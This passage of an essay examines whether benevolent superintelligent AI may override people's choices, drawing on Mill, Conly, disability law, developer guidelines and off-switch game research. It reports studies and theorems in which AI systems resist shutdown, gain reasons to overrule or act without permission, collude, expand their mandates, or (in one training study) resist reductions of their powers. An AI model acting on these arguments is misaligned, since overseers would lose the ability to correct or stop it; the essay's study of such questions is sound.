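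The last is about *sovereignty*. A life belongs to the person who lives it. Mill writes that a reasonably sensible person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is best in itself.

A machine that really knew better would defeat the argument from knowledge, that outsiders are likely to misjudge what is good for a person. This weakens appeals to Mill against benevolent machines, because he considered that risk of error the strongest argument against interfering in people's private conduct. The argument from development survives, since people don't exercise their own judgement when a machine decides for them, however well it decides. But a wise machine could take this into account. It might let a young man waste a month's pay so that he learns from it, and stop him from gambling away his house. The argument from sovereignty is unaffected, because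 a person's right to decide never depended on choosing well, just as the right to decorate one's own house doesn't depend on having better taste than the neighbours.

Mill's theory supports individual sovereignty less firmly than his language suggests. He ultimately appeals to utility, meaning people's long-term interests, and critics have long asked why a utilitarian should respect a choice that makes the chooser worse off. Someone who wants sovereignty to hold against a superintelligence probably has to give up Mill's defense and treat sovereignty as a basic principle.

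Mill also made an exception that a superintelligence could use. He thought liberty was for adults in societies able to improve through free and equal discussion, and that other peoples should obey a wise despot if they were lucky enough to find one. This view suited his employer, the East India Company, which ruled much of India. Even if a superintelligence considered all of humanity backward, people would still pass Mill's test, because they can learn from discussion whether or not something more intelligent exists. The exception is still a warning, because Mill applied his own test badly to people the company governed.

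### What a diagnosis leaves open

Machines can already outperform doctors at some diagnostic tasks. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which could ask about a simulated patient, order tests and revise its diagnosis as the results came in. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

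The doctors in Microsoft's simulation worked alone, without the specialists they might normally consult, and a simulation cannot measure whether patients recover. Microsoft, which announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), plans a hospital study. Other researchers have already tested an OpenAI model on real emergency cases, where it matched or beat doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lung who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the drug was failing, while the model correctly suspected that the patient's history of lupus was the cause.

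Even when a machine diagnoses a patient correctly, the right treatment can depend on what the patient values. In ProtecT, a British trial, more than 1,600 men with early prostate cancer had surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring. Fifteen years later, about 3% had died of the cancer, with little difference between the groups. Monitoring roughly doubled the share of men whose cancer spread, to about 9%, while surgery left more men incontinent and impotent. Two men with the same diagnosis could therefore choose differently without either making a medical mistake.

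Even the right amount of testing depends partly on values. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the Microsoft study, reports that one setting of the system diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at $2,397 per case, while a more thorough setting diagnosed 85.5% correctly at $7,184. Each additional correct diagnosis therefore cost about $85,000. Whether that is worth paying depends on what a missed diagnosis would do to the patient, what else the money could buy, and how much the patient dreads more tests.

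A machine could perhaps also learn a patient's values. Researchers who pooled 16 studies in 2006 found that relatives and other stand-ins had correctly guessed patients' treatment wishes only 68% of the time. A system that had interacted with a patient for years could probably do better, and it would be foolish to ignore its prediction if he were unconscious. But if he is awake, he can tell the doctors what he wants, and being able to predict his choice doesn't entitle anyone to make it for him.

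### Conly's case for coercion

Sarah Conly, an American philosopher, thinks we trust people's choices too much. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she draws on decades of psychology showing that people misjudge risks and favour the present over the future, often even when they know about these errors. As a result, they fail to get what they themselves want. A smoker who longs to see her grandchildren grow up gains little from a state that respects her decision to buy cigarettes. Conly would ban them. She accepts coercion under roughly these conditions:

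1. The activity conflicts with people's own long-term aims.
2. The ban would work.
3. Its benefits would be greater than its costs.
4. It is the most efficient way to prevent the harm.

Conly claims that the state sometimes knows better than people do how they can get what they want, but she does not claim to know what they should want. She prefers open bans to nudges, which she considers both manipulative and too weak.

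Some of her critics doubt that the state knows enough. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped invent nudging, reviewed her book sympathetically but worried that officials make mistakes and that people's tastes vary too much for a single rule. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that no planner could find out what people truly prefer, how biased they are, or how much they already correct for their biases, as a dieter does by keeping no biscuits in the house.

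These are good objections to a health ministry, but much weaker ones to a system that knows every smoker individually. Conly's second condition would hardly restrain such a system either. Bhutan banned the sale of tobacco in 2004 and lifted the ban in 2021 after years of smuggling, but a superintelligence could easily stop smuggling. Many of the practical obstacles to Conly's programme would therefore disappear, and anyone still opposed would have to object on principle.

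Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that a paternalist wrongs someone by substituting their own judgement for that person's on a matter that is properly that person's to decide, and that this is disrespectful even when the paternalist is correct. Conly replies that recognising weaknesses everybody has is no insult. That is a fair answer between human beings, because the official who bans cigarettes has the same weaknesses as the smoker and has to obey the same law. A superintelligence would not share those weaknesses, and the ban would not restrict it, so it could not give Conly's answer.

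### The price of a climb

Suppose a climber who expects to live another 40 years wants to attempt a mountain that kills one in every thousand people who try it. The expected loss of life is:

0.001 × 40 years = 0.04 years, or about 15 days

If one climber in a thousand loses 40 years of life and the other 999 lose nothing, the average loss is about 15 days. No individual climber loses 15 days, but a system can compare that average with whatever the climber gains.

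If only lifespan counts, the climber gains nothing and the system should stop the climb. Williamson's humanoids reason this way about sweets. The same system would have less reason to stop old climbers, since someone with five years left would lose less than two days on average. It would also have to do something about cars, because an American runs a roughly similar risk in about a decade of ordinary driving.

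The result changes if we count how much the climb matters to the climber. Ruth has dreamt of climbing this mountain since childhood and would give up 30 days of life to do it. Tom is going because his friends are, and would give up five days at most. On balance, Ruth comes out about 15 days ahead and Tom about 10 days behind. A system that served people's own aims would let Ruth go and stop Tom, even though the risk is the same for both.

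Now suppose that making one's own decisions is part of a good life, and that deciding this for himself is worth 12 days to Tom. Stopping him would save him 15 days but lose him 17, so the system should let him make his mistake.

| What counts | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan only | Stop | Stop |
| The climber's own valuation | Let go | Stop |
| Own valuation, plus 12 days for deciding | Let go | Let go |

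I made up the 12 days, and Tom's result depends on that figure. If deciding for himself were worth only five days, the system should stop him after all. On a mountain that killed one climber in fifty, the expected loss would be more than nine months, and the system should stop Ruth too unless she valued the decision at more than eight months of her life. This approach treats choosing for oneself as one good among several, which the machine weighs against each other. Under Mill's argument from sovereignty, the machine has no business weighing them for Tom or Ruth, even if it does so correctly.

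### Informing, nudging, delaying and forbidding

Mill argues that an officer may grab a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and then let him cross, provided he is an adult who can think clearly. By that rule, a system should warn Ruth and Tom and do no more.

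A warning may be all that Tom needs. If he believes the risk of dying is one in ten thousand, he expects the climb to shorten his life by a day and a half on average, and the true figure could change his mind. But even a true warning can steer people. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors, patients and students to choose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. Of those given the odds as chances of surviving, 18% chose radiotherapy, compared with 44% of those given the same odds as chances of dying. A system has to describe the risk to Tom somehow, and one with a good enough model of him could predict which description would keep him at home.

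A nudge uses such effects on purpose while leaving every option open. The system might book Tom on an easier route and let him change the booking. People can be relaxed about nudges partly because most of those designed by humans have little effect. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found in 2022 that nudges tested by two large American nudge units changed behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. If a superintelligence could design a nudge that worked on Tom 99 times in 100, his freedom to refuse it would mean little in practice.

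Delay helps when someone is in a temporary state. In 1978 the researcher Richard Seiden reported on 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. Many years later, 94% of them were still alive or had died of natural causes. Brief interference therefore seems to have saved most of them decades of life. Delay would not help Ruth, who has wanted to climb for thirty years, and she might miss the only week of good weather. A system that kept finding reasons to delay her would in effect be forbidding the climb.

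Only forbidding the climb is certain to keep Tom off the mountain. A human government would have to close the mountain to everyone, which would deny Ruth her climb in order to protect Tom. A machine could stop Tom alone, which is fairer to Ruth but harder on Tom, because he would learn that the system had judged that he didn't care enough about climbing. Most people would probably prefer a crude law that also applied to all their friends.

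### Giving up self-rule for good

Mill would let Ruth risk her life but not sell herself into slavery. He writes that the principle of freedom "cannot require that [a person] should be free not to be free." Someone who sells themselves into slavery gives up all later use of their liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting people decide what to do with their own lives.

If a whole population voted to obey a superintelligence permanently, Mill's argument against voluntary slavery would count against letting the vote bind them. Oddly, a benevolent system that followed Mill would override their vote by refusing the offer, so that they could keep making their own choices.

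The comparison is imperfect, since people might give up collective self-government and keep most of their personal freedom. Mill's argument also seems to rule out deadly risks, which he allows, because death ends a person's liberty more thoroughly than slavery does. A narrower reading avoids this problem: the law doesn't have to stop anyone from working for a master without pay, but it can refuse to force them to return if they leave. Mill leans this way when he says that almost every agreement, apart from those about money, should allow some way out. On this reading, people may let a machine run as much of their lives as they like, provided that neither the machine nor anyone else stops them from changing their minds.

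### The dignity of risk

Many disabled people have lived under well-meaning protectors who were supposed to know better. "The Dignity of Risk", a 1972 article by Robert Perske, argued that overprotection could smother people with intellectual disabilities, and that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety". Perske, an American, had studied services in Scandinavia, where he met people who travelled, worked and took ordinary chances that American institutions would not have allowed. His argument may also apply to Wackenheim, whom officials protected from his own job.

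The usual legal tool for protection is guardianship, in which a court lets someone else decide where a person lives, how they spend their money and which treatment they receive. In 2013 a Virginia court heard the case of Jenny Hatch, a 29-year-old woman with Down's syndrome. She wanted to live with the friends who employed her in their thrift shop. Her mother and stepfather wanted a guardianship that would let them keep her in a group home. The judge made her friends her guardians for only one year and told them to help her learn to make her own decisions.

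In *supported decision-making*, a person chooses supporters who explain and discuss the options and help carry out the decision, but the person makes the decision. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to provide the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention told states to abolish substitute decision-making entirely. It said that if nobody can find out what a person wants, others should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences instead of their best interests. Peru largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults in 2018, but Australia and Canada have recorded their view that the convention still allows others to decide in some cases.

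The evidence on how well this works is encouraging but thin. Evaluators of a Massachusetts pilot with only nine participants reported that people grew more confident and that nobody had abused them. Nina Kohn and colleagues warned in 2013 that almost nobody had studied what happens between supporters and the people they support, and that a forceful supporter might be the one making the decisions. Better evidence comes from psychiatry, where some patients write down while they are well how they want to be treated in a crisis. Mark de Jong and colleagues pooled four randomised trials of such statements in 2016 and found that they reduced compulsory admissions to hospital by 23%. So giving patients more say can also reduce the need for force, at least in this setting.

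Under Article 12, a person's lesser ability to decide does not justify someone else deciding for her. If that is right for Jenny Hatch, it is hard to see why a machine's greater ability should take away everyone else's authority over their own choices. But Kohn's worry would be much greater if the supporter were a machine. Hatch could notice when a friend was being pushy and ask another friend, whereas someone whose only supporter was a superintelligence might never notice that they had stopped making the decisions.

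### What developers tell their models

AI companies already have to decide how much their systems should protect people who have not asked for protection. Anthropic published detailed guidance for its model, Claude, in January 2026, and admits in *Claude's new constitution* that the model's behaviour may not always live up to it. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to do it the user's way. When a legal activity endangers only the person who asks about it, Claude should usually put their autonomy first, so it would give Ruth her advice about ropes, perhaps with a word of concern.

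Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". They consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve should get a different kind of help. The test is sensible, but it requires Claude to guess what people would think if they reflected, and a more confident system could use the same guess to overrule them. Askell and Carlsmith partly guard against this by ruling out manipulation, including techniques that exploit people's biases, which would exclude some of the more effective nudges.

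In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible, and does not want its models to steer people towards goals of the models' own. If someone seems to be in imminent danger, the model should try to prevent harm, but only within the conversation. For users under 18, safety comes first even when it conflicts with other goals. Mill drew a similar line between children and adults.

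Both companies therefore mostly prefer to inform people rather than forbid them, and they let their models decline to help. Declining is fairly harmless while a person can get help from a book, a friend or a rival company's model. But if machines run everything, refusing to help can have the same effect as a ban. For example, a system that controls the only road to the mountain can stop Ruth from climbing it by declining to take her there.

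In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should actively help people flourish as well as avoid harm. They come from universities and several AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They point out that people may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding, so a system that gives users whatever they prefer can serve them badly. They also acknowledge that a system built to promote flourishing could easily become paternalistic, especially if it hides its values and calls its nudges benevolent.

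Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance from imposition by who sets the goals. In *consented guidance*, users authorise a system to help them live up to aims they have chosen, whereas in *technocratic imposition* somebody else chooses the aims. One user could pick a system that only follows instructions, and another could pick one that encourages her to practise the piano. They call this relationship "scaffolded autonomy" and compare it to hiring a lawyer or a doctor, who knows more than the client but leaves them the final choice.

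This is close to supported decision-making, and I think it is the right starting point, but it leaves some difficulties. A client can get a second opinion from an equally good lawyer, so the proposal depends on having many centres of oversight instead of one. Many users will never choose any aims, so whoever sets the defaults will choose for them. The paper also allows standards suited to a system's role to override users' preferences sometimes, but it does not specify precisely when. A doctor who refuses to prescribe useless antibiotics is following such a standard, but the humanoids believe they are following one too.

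### What would settle it

Observation could settle part of this. Researchers could ask people facing risky decisions to write down what they hoped to get out of life, and have a system privately record what it would have chosen for them. The people would then choose for themselves, and some years later the researchers could compare the results with what each person had written. If people who went against the system's judgement did about as well by their own standards as those who happened to agree with it, Conly's argument would fail even for very capable machines. If they did much worse, despite clear information and time to think, her argument would be much stronger than it is now. People would have to record their aims beforehand because they often come to accept whatever happens to them, and a machine able to change their minds could make any decision look right afterwards.

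A second study could test Mill's claim that people develop by making their own choices. It would protect some people from their mistakes more than others and compare how much each group's decision-making improved. If the more protected group learned just as much from advice and simulations, there would be less reason to let anyone make serious mistakes.

No result would refute the argument from sovereignty, because Ruth can believe that her life is hers to direct without believing that she will direct it well. But a large share of cases could be handled without Ruth and Tom agreeing about this. Tom could ask the system in advance to stop him from doing foolish things to impress his friends, as psychiatric patients make plans for a crisis, and Ruth could decline the service. This would not help with children, or with people in a crisis who had made no plan. It also would not fully settle Tom's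 case if he told the system on the morning of the climb that he had changed his mind, because the system would then have to work out which of his two instructions to obey.

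## Whether people could keep a check on systems more capable than they are

The system's choice between Tom's two instructions would matter less if he could complain afterwards, get the decision overturned or move to another system. The same goes for a whole society. Sparrow objects to benevolent rule because people could not remove the ruler. If people could contest and reverse what the machines did, most of the complaint about domination would disappear, and handover would be much like hiring an excellent civil service. Otherwise, people would depend entirely on the machines being good and staying good.

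People do control some others who are stronger or know more than they do. Parliaments command armies, and patients can dismiss their surgeons. But generals and surgeons are only somewhat more capable than the people who oversee them, and only in some respects.

### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, wrote *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026) about what happens when the gap in capability between people and machines becomes very large. Rost draws on three political philosophers who wrote about human experts.

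Robert Dahl criticised *guardianship*, the old idea that those who know best should govern. In Rost's account, Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone has in practice, and that no group had ever shown it had enough. A benevolent superintelligence might have enough of both, in which case this part of Dahl's argument would fail, as Mill's argument from knowledge does.

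David Estlund rejects the inference that people who know more should be in charge, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy." A nutritionist may know what a stranger should eat for dinner, but she has no right to make him eat it. Estlund's objection doesn't depend on human failings, so he could grant that a machine would choose better policies and still ask what entitles it to impose them. Someone who favors handing control to machines might reply that good results are entitlement enough, but then somebody has to be able to tell whether the results are good.

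Joseph Raz's *service conception* offers the strongest case that a machine could have legitimate authority. It holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning as long as they can judge its record. A driver can sensibly follow a navigation app without knowing how it picks a route, because she has noticed that it gets her home sooner.

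Rost points out that Raz limits this to cases where people can still judge the record for themselves. The driver can go back to her old route for a week and compare the times, but nobody could run the world for ten years without the superintelligence to see how the results differed. People would have to rely on measures such as income, health and reported happiness, and the machine might be the only one able to tell whether these still reflected what people cared about.

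### Six tests

Rost proposes six tests for any plan to give an AI system a role in government, and tries each on an existing institution before applying it to a superintelligence.

| Test | What it asks | Existing case | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and accept its reasons? | Secret risk scores in criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
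| Accountability | Can anyone demand answers and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Objections by national parliaments in the EU | Fails, but better institutions might help |
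| Resilience | Does everything else keep working if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Politicians keep a fairly good check on central banks. They leave interest rates to the banks because elected governments are tempted to overheat the economy for short-term gain. In return, the bank publishes its minutes, its governor answers questions from legislators, and politicians choose the next governor. The legislators don't need to be better economists than the governor, because they have staff who can follow the argument and everyone can see whether inflation is on target.

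The other cases are less convincing. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, for six months at most. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. But he lived among people who expected him to resign and could have made him regret staying on. Modern emergency powers have often outlasted the emergency. In the EU, if enough national parliaments think a draft law should be a national matter, they can show it a "yellow card", but the Commission then only has to review the draft. When twelve parliaments triggered the first yellow card in 2012, the Commission withdrew its draft but said it did so because the draft lacked political support.

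Rost then imagines a superintelligent authority with one defined job, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty, which it sincerely tries to do. National and local governments keep all their other powers. People can override the system, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Rost argues that it would still fail four of the tests, however its designers built it.

Placing a single superintelligence above human governments fails the test of *legitimacy* because people could not follow its reasons. Wisconsin's supreme court faced a milder version of this problem in 2016, when it let judges consult a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. The company kept the program's workings secret, but a person could have understood them. A superintelligence might reason in ways that no human could follow even with full access. The arrangement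 fails on *non-domination* because reforming institutions does not close the gap in ability between people and the machine. It fails on *subsidiarity* because the machine would do almost everything better than the governments below it, so there would always be a case for giving it more to do. It lacks *resilience* because everyone would depend on one system.

Rost thinks enforceable limits on the machine's job could repair subsidiarity, and using several systems could repair resilience. Repairing legitimacy and non-domination would require political theory that does not exist yet.

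The claim about legitimacy may be too strong, because people can often check an answer they could never have found. Someone who gives up on difficult sudokus can check a finished one in a minute. Some of what governments do can also be checked. For example, a town can see whether its new flood barrier works. But the effects of a pension reform take forty years to appear, and even then people will disagree about what caused them.

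Solving corrigibility would solve much of the problem of non-domination, so it is also odd to treat the first as a technical problem and the second as one for philosophers. If engineers built a switch that no machine could defeat, the machine would no longer have uncontrolled power over people, though people would still need to know when to use the switch.

Someone who favours handing control to machines could object that any ruler people cannot understand is bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, since existing institutions get mixed results on them. That shows the tests are sensible for human institutions, but not that they are right for machines. Supporters of a handover could drop the demand for public reasons and judge machines only by outcomes, but they would then again face Raz's problem of how to judge those outcomes.

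### Why the checks fail together

Rost argues that a superintelligence could defeat several checks at once. Legitimacy requires people to understand the machine's reasons, accountability requires them to assess its performance, and non-domination requires them to challenge its decisions. All three depend on people being able to evaluate the machine independently. At a central bank, by contrast, one check can make up for another. If the minutes are uninformative, legislators can question the governor, and if the governor is evasive, they can appoint someone else next time.

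Some made-up figures show how much this matters. Suppose there are three checks, and each misses a serious error one time in ten. If they miss errors independently of one another, the chance that all three miss the same one is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If three committees each miss one serious error in ten, and they miss errors independently, only one in a thousand gets through all three. But if they all rely on the same people, who cannot understand the machine, they will tend to miss the same errors, and up to one in ten will get through. A fourth committee would hardly help if it relied on the same briefing. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their account of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together.

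### Why a helpful machine might let people stop it

*Corrigibility* is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by people. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he added that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He did not discuss whether the machines would allow this. A machine with almost any goal, including a kind one, has a reason to protect its power supply, because the machine cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off.

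*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot's objective is to do whatever is good for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to her, and the robot cannot tell which. If it acts at once, the average result is:

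½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2

If the robot waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average rises to 5. Now suppose she makes a mistake with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is. Waiting then yields:

½ × (1 − *e*) × 10 + ½ × *e* × (−6) = 5 − 8*e*

This is better than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.375, so a robot that cares only about her good should let her decide even if she is wrong 37% of the time.

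A robot lets a person switch it off because her decision gives it information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this depends on the robot being unsure what she wants and on her being reasonably good at choosing it. Neither condition holds when a self-driving car takes a toddler to nursery. The car already knows it should drive there safely, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch because a toddler can't judge when to use it.

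A superintelligence might come to see every adult like that toddler. Even if it respected people's judgement more than that, it would have less need to ask as it learned what they wanted. The table extends the same example, with the good action always worth 10. Its last column gives the highest error rate at which the robot still does better by waiting.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Loss if it is bad | Waiting is better if she errs less than |
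|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 37.5% of the time |
| 90% | 6 | 6.3% |
| 99% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 600 | 37.7% |

A machine that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision, even if she never makes mistakes, and loses something if she ever does. The last row is more encouraging, because it shows that even a very confident machine should ask someone who is wrong a third of the time if the rare bad outcome is terrible enough. But this holds only if the machine still has some doubt and people can recognise the terrible outcome when they see it.

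Designers could try to keep the machine unsure about what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that giving a robot more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes it less useful, and that the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from, as a superintelligence would.

### What later work found

Later theorists have mostly made the result look more fragile. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that works out what a person wants from a series of orders. They proved that always obeying is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. The less rational the person was, the more the robot eventually gained by overruling them, a finding close to Conly's argument for banning cigarettes.

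But the robot could be wrong about people. It disobeyed more than it should have when it overlooked something the person cared about, and obeyed more when it allowed for things that turned out not to matter. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend making robots err on the side of obedience for now. They also suggest checking how a robot responds to its first order. A robot that learns in a particular way should follow nearly any first order, so if it is inclined to refuse, it has probably overlooked something the person cares about.

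A machine may also have information that people lack. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she can observe whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant can observe whether its code suits the old system or the new one. They cannot share this information, and all four combinations are equally likely. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code on the new system only fails, for a payoff of −1.

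If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to say yes only when she has the new system, and the average result is:

(−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1

If it runs old code without asking and checks with her only about new code, the average is:

(3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75

So the assistant should sometimes act without permission, even though she is perfectly rational and it wants only what she wants.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make the decision alone without any loss. A superintelligence that knew everything people knew would have no practical reason to consult them. Equally, if the machine could pass on everything it had observed, and people could use it as well as the machine could, it could leave every decision to them without loss. This makes Rost's question about comprehension more important, because people lose little by keeping control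 if they can understand a machine's explanations, but every veto may leave them worse off if they can't. Partial explanations do not always help. Garber and colleagues found cases in which a machine doing its best for people defers to them *less* when they are better informed.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers a machine that suspects people's answers are misleading, perhaps because they are lying or deceiving themselves. In one example, an assistant is 90% sure that Alice would like a certain hotel. With Neth's numbers, it should book without asking if the chance that her answer would be misleading is more than about 1.2%. It would still listen to her opinion, because listening has no downside, but it might then ignore it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to defer when it is too sure of what people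 want and knows they are irrational.

The off-switch game was attractive because the machine would defer whenever it might be wrong, so designers would not have to specify human values correctly. Neth's most serious objection is that if this deference depends on the machine's initial beliefs about people, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

Making a machine indifferent to being shut down is not easy either. Three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocent will often try to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, or to make them press it, even when the agents lose something by doing so.

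A machine that knows what people want therefore needs some reason to defer other than usefulness. It might value their control directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses a robot that aims to preserve people's power to reach whatever goals they may have. In simple models, this robot asks for confirmation because people make mistakes. It also commits in advance to how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. This design is much closer to what republicans want, but the robot still decides for itself what preserves people's power, so it could overrule a decision it thought would leave them with less.

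### A mind of its own or a servant's

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (2026), Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn trained the same small language model on three sets of principles to test the effects of giving it a strong character or making it subordinate. The *virtuous* set follows Aristotle's ethics and encourages excellence, self-worth and independence. The *subordinate* set follows his notorious account of the "natural slave" and requires the model to let humans set its goals. The *generic* set promotes helpfulness and harmlessness.

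The researchers then asked the models about 779 statements, including some about wanting more power or less monitoring, and counted the answers that would be dangerous coming from a superintelligence. They also gave the models 240 harmful requests, such as asking for help with cybercrime.

| Principles | Risky attitudes | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 53.5% | 2.5% |
| Generic | 37.1% | 10.8% |
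| Subordinate | 15.4% | 18.8% |

The columns come from slightly different versions of each model, because the versions in the first column had extra training on questions about power and oversight. The general pattern also appeared in larger models acting as assistants at fictional organisations. Virtuous models resisted more when staff tried to reduce their powers, while subordinate ones were more willing to do harm.

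The first column includes some harmless ambitions, since a wish to be more creative counts as risky. But the two models differ most on the questions that matter most here. On independence from human oversight, the virtuous model gave risky answers 65% of the time and the subordinate one 1.7%. Del Pinal and colleagues do not claim that a virtuous superintelligence would harm anyone. They think it might well let people flourish, but that whether it did "would not be entirely up to us".

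The qualities people admire in a free person, such as confidence and a refusal to take arbitrary orders, make a powerful machine harder to control. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that good character will make machines safe to live under. A machine without those qualities is only as good as whoever gives it orders, and that danger leads some people to favour handing control to machines. If machines have interests, training them to fit the description of a natural slave would also be a serious wrong.

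The trade-off may be less strict than it looks, because a system can accept being stopped without obeying every command. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd and still hand over his rifle when his commander relieves him. Similarly, under Anthropic's guidance, Claude may decline to take part in something it thinks wrong but should not resist legitimate correction or shutdown. Del Pinal and colleagues did not train a model on that combination alone, so their results don't show how well it would work.

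### Mandates, rivals, expiry dates and vetoes

Institutions could also limit what a machine is able to do, whatever its character. The simplest limit is a narrow mandate, and the main threat to it is the machine's success, which makes people willing to let it do more. A superintelligence with authority only over pandemics might do so well that parliaments vote to give it the hospitals too. During an outbreak it might close the airports without the authority to do so, and people might be grateful. It could later point out, correctly, that diseases also spread through farms and crowded housing, which would be an argument for extending its authority to those as well.

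Nobody has seized power, and each extension of the mandate was popular. Rost suggests a constitution that is hard to amend, emergency rules agreed in advance and an independent body to decide where the mandate ends. These would slow the expansion, but people would also have to turn down better hospitals in order to run their own, and keep doing so for generations.

Using several rival systems would avoid dependence on one, and *AI 2040* relies partly on this when it spreads AI development across dozens of companies. A system with a reason to expose another's mistakes could also find flaws that no human auditor would notice, and people might be able to assess one specific criticism even if they could not assess the whole policy. This works only if the systems differ enough to notice different flaws, and those that learned from the same data may not. Rivals capable of exposing one another could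 also collude instead. Even if power were perfectly balanced among the systems, people would have no part in governing unless they could decide which systems stayed in power.

If a machine's authority has an expiry date, supporters have to organise a majority to keep the machine, instead of opponents having to organise one to remove it. This helps because people rarely campaign against something that works. But renewal becomes a formality if nobody can manage without the machine. To avoid that, people would need to keep power stations and courts that they could run themselves, and practise running them, as hospitals test their backup generators. This would be expensive, and it would be fair to question the expense if the machine had never broken down.

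A *human veto* suits decisions that are rare, slow and hard to undo. Nobody could review a million decisions a day, and anyone who tried would soon approve them unread. A system could therefore run the traffic lights alone but have to ask before altering the climate. Neth discusses Stuart Russell's example of a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky orange forever. People should have a say in such a plan, and the last row of the off-switch table suggests that a benevolent machine would often agree. But they could veto the orange sky only if they were told about it. The machine would probably write the summary of the plan, so the veto would depend on its honesty or on a rival machine able to read the full plan.

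These measures would work better together than separately, provided they did not all rely on the machine for information. They would also work better if people introduced them early, while still able to run things without the machine.

### Britain's call for permanent human control

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that nations should unite behind one principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

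1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these into an international "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027.

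The word "always" would rule out a permanent handover of control, even to a benevolent system that most people had voted for. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first guardrail. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Taken literally, the principle would forbid building those systems until such proof existed, but none of the four guardrails includes that ban.

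The first and last guardrails may also conflict, if Del Pinal and colleagues are right that a more subordinate machine is easier to misuse. Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI, but several G20 governments do not hold free elections. If one of them had firm control of a superintelligence, that would satisfy the principle, but its citizens would still be ruled by a government they could not freely choose.

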